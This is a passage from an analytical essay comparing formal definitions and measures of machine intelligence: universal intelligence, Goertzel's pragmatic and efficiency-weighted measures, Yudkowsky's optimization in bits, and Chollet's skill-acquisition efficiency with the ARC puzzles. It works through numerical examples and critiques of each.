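3. Therefore a measure of intelligence should not count such worlds.

The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* similarly criticizes Legg and Hutter for testing agents even on programs known to be inconsistent with our universe.

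The first premise is true, but it rules out fewer environments than it seems to, because computers in this world can run many strange programs. For example, someone could easily write a video game in which dropped objects rise. The post accepts that the full range of programs may be suitable for an agent that plays arbitrary computer games.

Some environments are too big to occur. Hibbard cites an estimate by Seth Lloyd that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits and can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations. But the first few turns of a short program usually need far less. Few of the strange environments that affect the score are therefore physically impossible, so most of the disagreement is about how much weight they should get.

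The second premise is less secure, because it can be hard to tell which skills are useless. Goertzel and Monroe remark that people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions. A program that works well in 17-dimensional space can be very useful, even though nobody will ever walk around in one, because a table with 17 columns of numbers describes points in such a space.

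Strange environments can also reveal weaknesses that matter in ordinary ones. Deep Blue's inability to cope with changed rules shows how narrow its ability is, even if nobody ever plays by those rules. A supporter of real weights can fairly reply that such failures matter only as evidence about real situations that may come up later. But if unforeseen situations count, the weights have to cover a wide range of environments, which moves the measure back towards Legg and Hutter's.

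The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that intelligence includes only skills worth having. Legg and Hutter wanted to capture machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense", including in machines very different from people. For that purpose, a skill can be part of intelligence without being useful to anyone. Someone who wants to know which system will do well in a hospital or a warehouse has much more reason to accept the argument.

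### Estimating the weights

Someone who accepts the argument still has to find the weights. Goertzel's 2010 work describes a way to estimate them by observing a real system in a real environment. For example, a log of everything a delivery robot met in a year would give rough frequencies for that robot.

Such a log is least informative about rare events. If an emergency happens on one day in 10,000, a log of 1,000 days has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the emergency is weighted by its true frequency, an agent that handled it disastrously would lose only about a ten-thousandth of a point, since rewards stay between 0 and 1. One can weight emergencies by importance as well as frequency, but then someone has to judge how important each one is.

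*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests a way to avoid listing environments. The method starts with Legg and Hutter's weights and updates them on data from our universe. Each environment gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what people have observed, and drops out if it contradicts the data.

This would remove many irrelevant worlds, but it can't remove all the arbitrariness. Leike and Hutter's punishing environment behaves normally until the agent does something forbidden. If nobody has ever done the forbidden thing, the data fit that environment as well as an ordinary one, so they don't change the two environments' relative weights, which are set by the choice of reference machine.

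A commenter on the post objected that the agent itself should have to work out which world it is in. Updating the weights would favour agents whose designers built in facts about our universe over agents that have to discover them. That is reasonable for predicting performance, but it is a drawback for anyone who thinks intelligence is the ability to discover such facts.

### Whose world, and when

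Technology changes which environments agents meet. An excellent horse-carriage driver from 1900 would score much lower with today's weights, despite being no less able. A score on real environments therefore needs a date. Opinions about which tasks matter change too. Schaul and colleagues note that people once treated arithmetic, memory and chess as signs of intelligence, but stopped once machines surpassed humans at them.

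Successful agents also change the environments they are used in. If programs come to write most business email, an agent that answers email will mostly deal with other programs. Weights measured before the agents went into use would then be out of date, because the agents selected using those weights would have changed the environment.

At any given time, different agents meet different environments. Suppose a person spends 90% of the time navigating buildings and 10% searching computer logs, and a program on a server does the reverse. The person scores 0.9 at navigating and 0.2 at searching logs, while the program scores 0.1 and 0.9.

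| Weights | Person | Server program |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| The person's | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| The program's | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Half and half | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The two agents score almost equally when each is scored with its own weights, based on the environments it actually meets. But under its own weights, a thermostat that keeps its room at the right temperature would score close to the maximum, because it never meets any other environment. Its breadth of zero would show how narrow it is, but the breadth measure has its own problems. Comparing the agents on one scale requires shared weights, and the choice of those weights then determines which agent scores higher.

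Goertzel and Monroe concede that this kind of measure always depends on who defines complexity. They add that finding the right language for describing the world may be a large part of intelligence, and that a measure that fixes the language in advance leaves this part out.

Goertzel's formula is even easier to rig than Legg and Hutter's. Hibbard had to construct a special reference machine to make chess dominate Legg and Hutter's formula, whereas anyone using Goertzel's can simply give chess a probability of 0.999. However, observation can show that a probability is wrong, which it can't do for a reference machine. A log of what people or programs actually do would show that they don't spend 99.9% of their time playing chess, though someone must still choose whose log to use.

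If testers publish the competence figures for each context along with the weights, others can work out how far the weights would have to move to change the ranking. The chess specialist overtakes the generalist only when chess has more than half the weight, so people who disagree about whether chess deserves 5% or 20% can still agree on the ranking. The person and the server program swap ranks when finding the way has less than about 47% of the weight, so near that point a small disagreement about the weights can change which one ranks higher.

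## Dividing success by the computation used

Two agents can do equally well at the same tasks even though one runs on a warehouse full of computers and the other on a phone. Universal intelligence and pragmatic general intelligence give them the same score. In 2010 Goertzel published a second measure, which divides what an agent achieves by the computation it uses, so the agent on the phone scores higher.

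### Efficient pragmatic general intelligence

Goertzel calls this measure efficient pragmatic general intelligence. It takes the agent's expected performance on each goal, divides it by the computation spent on that goal, and adds up the results with the same weights as before. In the notation of the earlier formula, with Q for the amount of computation, it reads

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · V(π, μ, g, T) · [ Σ η(Q) / Q ]

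η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of computation while pursuing goal g in environment μ during window T. If the agent always uses 10 units, the bracketed term equals 1/10.

Dividing by computation makes the score a property of a particular program on a particular machine, rather than of the rule π alone. Two machines can choose the same actions in every situation, one by a long search and the other by a shortcut, and the one that uses the shortcut will score higher.

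The formula divides before averaging, which favours agents whose computation use varies widely. Suppose an agent uses 1 unit half the time and 1,000 units the other half. Its bracketed term is about 0.5, the same as for an agent that always uses 2 units, although it uses about 500 units on average.

Dividing each goal's success by the computation used also changes the goals' weights. A goal that takes 1,000 units of computation adds only a thousandth of what it would add to pragmatic general intelligence. Curing a disease, however important, will count for little if every way of doing it takes a lot of computation.

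### Optimization measured in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea in a series of blog posts in 2008, which defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Measuring Optimization Power* explains how to put a number on the optimization. One ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

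optimization in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

For example, a courier with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. If only 36 of these are at least as short as the courier's route, the courier has achieved about 16.6 bits of optimization. Finding the single shortest route would be 21.8 bits of optimization. Each extra bit halves the chance that a randomly chosen route would do as well.

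This count needs only a ranking of outcomes, so it can compare agents that want different things. Average reward is less suitable. *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, another post in the series, points out that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five doesn't change its preferences.

But rare outcomes are not always hard to achieve. A reader of the posts gave the example of a program that must print ten million binary digits in which neighbouring digits always match. Only two outputs qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Yet a few lines of code are enough. Printing ten million digits that form a pleasant song is worth fewer bits, because there are many such songs, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because people see the short program at once, and that a solver that could only guess at random and receive "right" or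 "wrong" would find the first problem harder.

The word "cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which optimizes strongly but only at chess. The word "efficient" is meant to separate intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely outcomes. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, uses the same definition for general intelligence in *What is AGI?* (2013).

Yudkowsky first proposed dividing the bits by the resources used, but soon called this "very naive". *Economic Definition of Intelligence* compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio, although the second is far more capable. Random guessing needs about 2⁴⁰ tries, or 1.1 trillion, to achieve 40 bits, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind does about as well as chance. Random guessing would need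 about a trillion times as many tries to achieve 80 bits, but the second mind uses only twice as many operations as the first.

Yudkowsky's fallback was to ask which of two minds does better with the same resources. By this standard, natural selection is much less intelligent than human engineers, because engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. The comparison ranks minds without giving them scores, and it may not be able to rank some pairs.

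### Finite and insufficient

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This sets a condition on how a system works and does not divide its success by the computation it uses. In the book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang defends the condition by pointing out that every real system has finite hardware and that an intelligent system has to cope with this in realistic rather than idealized situations.

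Legg and Hutter object that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, every agent has them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

The first half of the objection works against a definition that only requires resources to be limited. It doesn't work against a ratio, because agents that all use some computation can still use very different amounts. It doesn't quite work against Wang's definition either, because all machines are finite but only some have too little time and knowledge for the tasks they face. A pocket calculator, for example, has finite hardware but enough resources for every sum it accepts, so it never has to neglect part of a task.

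The second half is stronger. Wang can reply that a far more powerful computer would still be intelligent if it took on problems it couldn't solve by brute force. But the definition would still exclude a computer that never faced such problems, however impressive its results. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a response to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

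Legg and Hutter raise a similar objection to a test by W. D. Smith, which uses only problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. They argue that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

### The rat

Legg and Hutter's best-known example is a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a person just because its brain is much smaller. If the rat's brain used a five-hundredth of the resources, dividing success by resources would make it 500 times as intelligent as a person.

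This is a good argument against dividing by computation, but not against every way of taking resources into account. If each agent is allowed as much computation as a human brain uses, the rat and the person tie, as Legg and Hutter say people would expect. Yudkowsky's comparison at equal resources could also explain why the rat seems remarkable. If its brain can do so much at that size, a larger brain of the same design might do much more than a human one.

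People consider speed when they judge intelligence. A student who solves a problem in a minute seems brighter than one who needs a day, and many IQ tests have time limits. But people don't seem to consider the size of the brain that did the work.

Legg and Hutter describe finding algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI. In their view, though, one has to measure intelligence before dividing it by the computation used, and the result measures something other than intelligence.

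### The giant look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies in a table. The table has an entry for every possible conversation up to a certain length, so the machine could pass the Turing test without working anything out. Legg and Hutter accept the machine as intelligent, however absurd its design, if it performs well enough.

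*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives a lookup table of replies a score of almost zero. The score is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the number of bits needed to describe the system. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe another. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. Each stored reply takes about 1,300 bits, so the whole table takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The logarithm of the number of replies is about 1,300, which gives a score of roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

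A program that multiplies numbers does much better than a multiplication table, which has to grow as the numbers get longer. The program can stay the same length while its number of possible outputs grows without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject only if it can cover ever more cases without a longer description. An electronic circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers doesn't know addition in this sense, because adding longer numbers takes a larger circuit.

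If the table's entries are in order, it would score as highly efficient on a measure that counts only the steps taken during the conversation. A machine can find any entry by repeatedly halving the part still to search, which takes about 1,330 comparisons, and that is very little computation for a fluent reply. To exclude the table, a measure has to count storage or the work of filling the table.

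Choi's measure, by contrast, counts the length of the program but not its running time. A short program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation gets a good score, even though it could not choose its first move in any practical amount of time.

Wang's definition excludes the table for another reason. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an intelligent system learns most of its solutions, and its answer to the same problem changes with experience. What one person says to Block's machine does not affect its replies to the next person.

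Nobody could build the table, since it would need vastly more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Choi also points out that one could ask about infinitely many sums in Chinese, so any finite rule book that answers them all must contain a method and not just a list. This gives some support to Legg and Hutter's use of the word "superfluous", because any machine that people can build and that does well in a very wide range of environments must already be far more compact than a table. The look-up table is a problem for their definition as an account of what "intelligence" means, but not for its use in ranking real machines.

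### Three agents

An invented example shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Agents A, B and C each attempt a simple puzzle and a human-type task. The shortest program for the puzzle is 1 bit long and the shortest for the human-type task is 7 bits long, so their universal weights are 1/2 and 1/128. In the agents' world, the puzzle makes up a tenth of the tasks they meet and the human-type task makes up nine tenths.

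| Agent | Puzzle | Human-type task | Cost in units | Score with universal weights | Score with real-world weights | Real-world score ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1,000 | **0.502** | 0.28 | 0.00028 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.407 | **0.89** | 0.089 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.15 | **0.15** |

Each agent comes first on one of the three scores. A comes first with universal weights because the puzzle counts for 64 times as much as the other task. B comes first with real-world weights. C comes first after division by the computation used, although it gets only a tenth of the available reward on the task that matters most. Dividing the universal scores by computation would also put C first.

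Agents that use less computation can score even higher. Some environments give the same reward whatever the agent does. A stone collects that reward without computing anything, so dividing its reward by the computation used means dividing by zero, which gives it an unlimited score.

Division can also lower the score when success improves. Suppose B could get full marks on both tasks by using 20 units of computation instead of 10. Its success would rise from 0.89 to 1.0, but its score would fall from 0.089 to 0.05.

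### Floors, budgets and curves

One repair is to rank agents by efficiency only if they first reach a minimum level of success. If the minimum real-world score is 0.5, only B qualifies, but if it is 0.1, all three qualify and C wins again. The minimum excludes stones, but someone has to choose it, and an agent that barely reaches it using little computation can still outrank a much more capable one.

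Another fix is to give every agent the same computation budget and ignore how much of it they use. With 10 units, B scores 0.89 and C scores 0.15, while A cannot finish. With 1 unit, only C can finish. With 1,000 units, all three can finish, and B scores highest under real-world weights, while A scores highest under universal weights.

A budget solves the problem of the rat, but it is unclear how an agent would use more computation than it normally needs. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* asked whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better or would be overwhelmed. If the budget is a whole data centre, a program may be able to use all of it, but a person has no way to use it.

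Testing each agent at many computation budgets avoids having to choose one, and produces a curve of success against computation. If one agent's curve is higher than another's at every budget, it is the better agent whichever budget one prefers. Such a curve is the simplest case of what economists call a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. The economist Robin Hanson recommended that approach to Yudkowsky.

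The single points in the table are enough to decide one comparison. With real-world weights, B does better than A with a hundredth of the computation, so no reasonable penalty for computation could rank A above B. The comparison between B and C remains open, because B does better but C uses less computation. With universal weights, all three comparisons are open. When curves cross, reducing them to one number requires deciding how much each computation budget counts, much like deciding how much each environment counts.

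Charging less steeply is another option. Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, proposes a score for comparing systems in use that divides by

[1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ

where T is the cost, T₀ is a reference cost and γ sets how heavily cost counts. Dividing the real-world scores by this with T₀ and γ both equal to 1 gives A 0.035, B 0.262 and C 0.089. B wins, because a tenfold difference in cost now only doubles the divisor. If γ is 3, C wins again. With universal weights C wins even when γ is 1, so the gentler penalty helps here only because B is so much better at the task with most of the weight.

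Jiang recommends calculating scores only for systems that meet a performance floor and stay within a budget, and calls the result a measure of efficiency, not a definition of intelligence. That seems the right description of any such score, since it shows which system to use for a job on a given budget.

### Which costs count

So far the computation used has been a single number, but a real machine uses time, memory and energy. A program that runs on 1,000 processors for a second does about as much computation as one that runs on a single processor for 1,000 seconds, but it finishes much sooner. Jiang says that these resources are not interchangeable and that testers should report them separately, unless they agree on how to combine them before they see the rankings. Goertzel also suggests treating time, memory and energy as separate quantities for an agent to minimize while it pursues its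 other goals.

Market prices could put everything on one scale. *Economic Definition of Intelligence* objects that this only passes the problem to whoever sets the prices, and foolish investors would set them badly. The trades a machine makes among its own resources don't reliably show what those resources are worth either. If it gives up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, memory may be worth twice as much, or the machine may be wasting half its processor time.

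Other recent proposals use physical quantities. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) counts the useful work an agent causes, and *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) counts what the agent learns.

| Proposal | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Choi | Logarithm of the number of independent outputs | Length of the system's description |
| Fagan | Physical work that serves the agent's goal | Information processed irreversibly |
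| Djordjevic | Gain in information useful for prediction and control | Energy dissipated while learning |
| Jiang | Compression multiplied by accuracy of prediction | A logarithmic function of resource cost |

Fagan subtracts whatever would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, so an agent gets no credit for a landslide it only watches, but it can get a lot for starting one. If flipping a single bit sets off a huge automated process that serves the agent's goal, the work is large and the information processed is tiny. Any agent with access to the switch will therefore score well, which makes it hard to separate intelligence from power.

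Djordjevic avoids part of this problem by counting what the agent has learned instead of its effect on the world. In one example, an agent sees two random bits in each of eight rounds. One bit determines which of two actions is right, and the other is irrelevant. Djordjevic compares an agent that learns the rule with one that memorizes all four combinations. Both always choose correctly, and each ends up with one useful bit of information. Djordjevic assumes that the first agent erases two bits per round and the second erases three, at the minimum energy that physics allows. The first therefore gains 1/16 of a useful bit per bit erased, and the second gains 1/24.

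The difference in efficiency follows from the assumed number of erasures. In a simulation of 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits, the rule learner succeeds in all of them and the memorizer in 54%. Djordjevic reports this breadth of success separately from efficiency. A trained system that has stopped learning gains nothing, so its efficiency is zero, but it may still be very capable.

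Measures that use actual energy consumption also depend on the hardware. If a program moves to a chip that needs half the energy, its success per joule doubles, even though it makes the same choices.

Computation done before the test is harder to assign to tasks. Suppose training B took a million units of computation. If people use B for a thousand tasks, each task takes 1,010 units including its share of the training, which is more than A takes. If they use it for a million tasks, each takes 11 units. B's efficiency depends on how many tasks people use it for. Leaving training out avoids this, but it lets designers do most of the computation in advance and count none of it.

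Human intelligence also depends on hidden earlier computation, because natural selection shaped the brain over billions of years. If we counted all of that, any human achievement would seem to require an extraordinary amount of computation. But if we leave out evolution when we score people, then on the same grounds we can leave out a program's training and the computation needed to build the table in Block's machine.

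## Intelligence as efficiency of learning

Training a program before a test can give it enough knowledge to do well without learning anything new during the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) built a definition of intelligence around this problem. He argues that skill at a task is no evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

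Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and can probably learn other difficult things too. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers worked out how to play and wrote the result into the program. Training data can replace the engineers' knowledge. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of a version with only some of the game's characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found winning strategies within days.

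*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related point about claims that AI has matched people. Performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the people making the claim choose the set. Chollet therefore asks how well a system handles situations that neither it nor its developers anticipated. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience.

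### The parts of the definition

Chollet attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to the program it produces. During training, the learner responds to situations from a task, gets feedback and keeps revising a "skill program" for the task. Learning then stops, and the latest skill program is tested on its own.

The definition has five parts:

- The **scope** is the set of tasks over which one measures the learner.
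- **Priors** are the relevant information the learner has before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information it receives during training.
- The **curriculum** is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that makes up the training.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the test goes beyond what the training covered.

Kolmogorov complexity turns three of these into numbers. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test. K(S) is its length in bits, and K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when x is available for free. If x contains S, then K(S | x) is close to zero. If x has nothing to do with S, it is about the same as K(S). Priors are the share of S that the learner already has at the start:

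priors = [ K(S) − K(S | learner at the start) ] / K(S)

Experience adds up what each new piece of data could tell the learner about S:

experience = Σ [ K(S | learner now) − K(S | learner now, new data) ] / K(S)

Experience counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner. Piano lessons add nothing to a learner's experience of chess, and neither does a chess rule the learner already knows. But if the learner forgets the rule and hears it again, the rule counts twice, so experience can exceed 1.

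Generalization difficulty compares S with S_train, the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations:

generalization difficulty = K(S | S_train) / K(S)

Suppose a delivery robot trains in a building where every door is unlocked. The simplest program that works there pushes every door. If the test building is the same, that program also passes the test, and the generalization difficulty is zero. If the test building has locked doors, S must also find and use keys, which the training program doesn't do. If the code for handling keys makes up 60% of S, the generalization difficulty is 0.6.

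A learner that always produces the simplest program that fits its training can therefore succeed only at tasks with almost no generalization difficulty. AIXI also uses Occam's razor, but it would avoid this mistake because it gives weight to more complicated programs too.

The curriculum also affects the result. Including a few locked doors in the training lowers the generalization difficulty of the test. If the training covers everything in the test, that difficulty falls to zero, and the learner gets no credit however fast it learns.

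### Combining the parts

Chollet's formula divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience:

intelligence = average over tasks of w · θ · Σ p(C) · [ generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Here θ is the required skill and w is the value someone places on the task. The sum runs over the curricula C that bring the learner up to θ, and p(C) is the probability of C. A task adds nothing to the sum if no curriculum brings the learner up to θ. Another version of the formula uses the highest skill each learner can reach instead of a fixed θ.

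Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, only one pattern of answers passes the test, and w and θ both equal 1. Two learners each start with 200 bits of the solution and get the other 800 from 100 examples that supply 8 bits each. The quick learner retains an example after seeing it once, while the slow learner has to see each one five times. The simplest program that fits the examples lacks 200 of the solution's 1,000 bits, so the generalization difficulty is 0.2. The third system in the table has the whole solution built in and learns nothing from the examples.

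| System | Examples seen, with repeats | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Slow learner | 500 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| Built-in solution | 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

All three end up with the same skill. The quick learner scores about four times as high as the slow one, as Chollet intended. But the program with the built-in solution scores as high as the quick learner even though it learns nothing, because the formula counts a bit of built-in knowledge the same as a bit of experience. A system that doesn't guess has to get all 1,000 bits from one or the other, so the sum of the two cannot fall much below 1.

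A wide scope solves most of this problem. If the scope contains 1,000 tasks of this kind, the program with one built-in solution averages 0.0002, while a learner that masters every task as quickly as the first averages 0.20. Failure on other tasks is therefore the main sign that a skill was built in. A developer who knew all 1,000 tasks in advance could still build in every solution, so testers have to keep the tasks secret.

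### Human tasks and core knowledge

Chollet limits the scope to tasks that people can do. He concludes from the "no free lunch" theorem that a system can do well only on problems that fit its assumptions, so one can measure intelligence only relative to some set of problems.

Human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet, quoted by Chen, says that AI researchers should "benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence (which is itself highly specialized)".

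A fair comparison also requires similar priors. People can't set aside what they were born with, so Chollet proposes giving machines tasks that assume only the knowledge all people share. He takes the list from research on "core knowledge" in infants by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues. It covers four areas:

- objects, which persist when out of sight, move as wholes and affect each other on contact;
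- agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently;
- small numbers, which one can compare, add and subtract;
- basic geometry, such as distance, direction and whether something is inside or outside.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, explains that a puzzle in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and any AI that had not trained on a large amount of text.

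This makes the comparison fairer but narrower, because much of what people learn quickly, such as a new colleague's sense of humour or the rules of an unfamiliar office, depends on language and culture. Solving grid puzzles could also become a specialized skill, since a developer who knows the format can generate millions of practice puzzles. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that ARC did not measure the generalization difficulty of its puzzles, and that nobody had established whether success on it predicted success elsewhere.

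### Learning speed in universal intelligence

Chollet sees two ideas in Legg and Hutter's informal definition, skill ("achieve goals") and generality ("in a wide range of environments"). He objects that achieving goals does not show where the skill came from. He also rejects the aim of a universal scale, because he thinks intelligence is always relative to a scope.

But Legg and Hutter had already considered defining intelligence as learning ability. They discuss the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity" and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. Legg and Hutter think the answer depends on how much time the agent has. An agent needs experience to solve a hard problem immediately, but with unlimited time it may need only trial and error. They conclude that intelligence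 is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. Their cap on total reward builds this into the formula, because an agent that learns late has less reward left to win.

Legg and Hutter also criticize most IQ tests for measuring what people already know and can do. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly on such a test. Legg and Hutter are more interested in "dynamic" tests, in which a tester gives feedback after each problem and the person has to use it on the next. A computer could replace the tester, which would reduce the cost and the risk of bias.

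The two definitions still differ in how they treat built-in knowledge. In the coin game with two-headed coins, an agent that always guesses two heads beats any agent that has to learn to do so, and universal intelligence counts this success in full. The same agent does badly with fair coins, so narrow knowledge helps little over a wide range of environments. Broad knowledge, such as a language model gains from training, can help in many environments and so raise its universal intelligence, whereas Chollet's formula would count the relevant part of that knowledge against the model.

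### Quantities nobody can calculate

Chollet's score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it for a real system, and it changes with the reference machine, just as universal intelligence does. The formula also requires the shortest program that performs a task, which people rarely know for tasks such as driving a car through a city. Upper bounds on complexity don't help much, because the ratio of two upper bounds can be too high or too low.

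Another problem is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the shortest solution to chess may be the impractical program that searches every possible continuation. Once a learner knows the rules and how to search, it has almost all the information in that program. Millions of practice games add almost nothing to its experience under the formula, even though developers use such practice to produce skill at chess. Using Levin's Kt instead would reduce the problem.

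It is also unclear where priors end and experience begins. Suppose a language model learns a task with a 1,000-bit solution from a few examples. If the count starts after its training, the model might already have 700 bits and get the other 300 from the examples. As fractions of the solution's length, priors and experience then add up to 1. If the count starts with the untrained network, the relevant parts of the training text become experience. If that network started with 50 bits and had to see the other 950 twenty times, priors and experience add up to about 19. The same model then scores about a nineteenth as much, if the generalization difficulty is unchanged.

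Checking either figure would require finding every passage in the training text that is relevant to the task. Developers seldom publish that text, and relevance can be indirect, since a page about knitting patterns may help with a puzzle about symmetry. The choice of starting point also matters for people. A 30-year-old's schooling is experience if the count starts at birth, but part of the priors if it starts on the day of the test.

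### Experts that no longer learn

A system that has stopped learning scores zero on any task it hasn't already mastered, no matter how expert it is at the others. But if a doctor could no longer form lasting memories and still diagnosed rare diseases brilliantly, most people would call the doctor intelligent.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives a machine version of this case. A language model with fixed parameters that always answers correctly in some field counts as intelligent in that field, even though it cannot learn. On this view, Chollet's measure captures a separate dimension of intelligence, the rate at which ability changes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, also accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

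Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, distinguishes intelligence, the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, from competence, the ability to use such knowledge to solve problems. Thomas concludes that many AI systems have high competence but low intelligence. Natural selection has no intelligence by this definition, because the knowledge it stores in DNA is not explanatory.

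The division is useful, but a system with fixed parameters may still be learning. A language model can pick up a new rule from examples in its prompt and apply it without any change to its parameters. The doctor likewise works out something new about each patient before forgetting it. Whether this counts as acquiring a skill depends on what one treats as a task. The doctor has learned nothing since losing the ability to form memories if diagnosis is a single task, but may still be learning very efficiently if each puzzling patient is a new task.

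### Chen's verdict

Chen tests learning efficiency against Carnap's four standards, alongside five other definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward optimization, adaptation to the environment, and prediction. Chen finds learning efficiency useful for research because it draws attention to how systems learn and away from who has the most data. Chen's main objection is that it departs too far from the ordinary use of the word. Chen cites studies that found children to be better learners than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. AI systems would also rank far above people, because they can quickly memorize hundreds of thousands of items.

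The example of children is somewhat persuasive, because few people think that a five-year-old is more intelligent than the same person at thirty. But adults learn many things, such as a new card game, faster than children do, partly because they already know similar games. Chollet's formula lowers their score for having that knowledge, so it may favour children even where adults learn faster.

The example of memorization is weaker. Chen describes learning efficiency as a comparison that assumes unlimited data and computing power. That misreads Chollet, whose formula divides by the relevant information a system receives. A machine that needs a million examples where a person needs three gets a low score, even if it processes them in a minute. Memorizing a list also involves no generalization if the test is the same list.

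Chen's best point is that learning curves can cross, so which learner is more efficient can depend on the skill level required. Suppose student A reaches 90% accuracy after 10 lessons and 99% after 100, while student B needs 20 lessons to reach 90% and 50 to reach 99%. If each lesson contains the same amount of relevant information, A is more efficient at reaching 90% and B at reaching 99%. Chollet's formula can handle this only because someone has to set the required skill θ, and that choice determines which student counts as more intelligent.

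Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction." Prediction can be spontaneous, as when someone plans a trip, or reactive, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Benefiting from a prediction means thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. A weather forecasting system predicts well but doesn't benefit from its forecasts, so it isn't intelligent by this definition.

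In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Chen considers the second person more intelligent because that person benefits more from the same prediction.

One weakness of the proposal is that a difference in benefit may reflect wealth instead of intelligence. In the example, reserving the presses takes money, so a poor person with the same idea would gain less. Chen gives no formula, and anyone who wrote one would still have to choose which futures count, how much each one counts, and whether to subtract what the agent already knew.

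Chen suggests testing people and machines in simulated worlds. For example, a laundry robot would predict the best time to hang out the clothes, and the tester would check how wet the clothes ended up. Chen expects that current AI agents would not meet the definition, because they only react to inputs and have no benefit of their own to pursue. The claim that they only react to inputs fits a model that gives a single quick answer better than today's agents, which compare plans and revise them as results come in.

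### Chollet's recent statements

Chollet has since applied his 2019 argument to language models. In a 2025 talk covered by The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said that the field's focus on ever larger models had blurred the line between memorized skill and general intelligence. In the abstract of another talk that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". He called for tests of how well AI can infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and acquire new skills as efficiently as people do.

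Besides adding memorized skill, pretraining can make a model better at learning new tasks from a few examples. This improvement would count toward intelligence under Chollet's formula, because a general ability to learn contains little information about the solution to any one task.

ARC Prize now also reports cost efficiency, which the formula leaves out. Its *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources." Dollar cost is much easier to measure than bits of experience, but it doesn't show how much a system knew beforehand, since a model that had memorized the answers would be very cheap to run.

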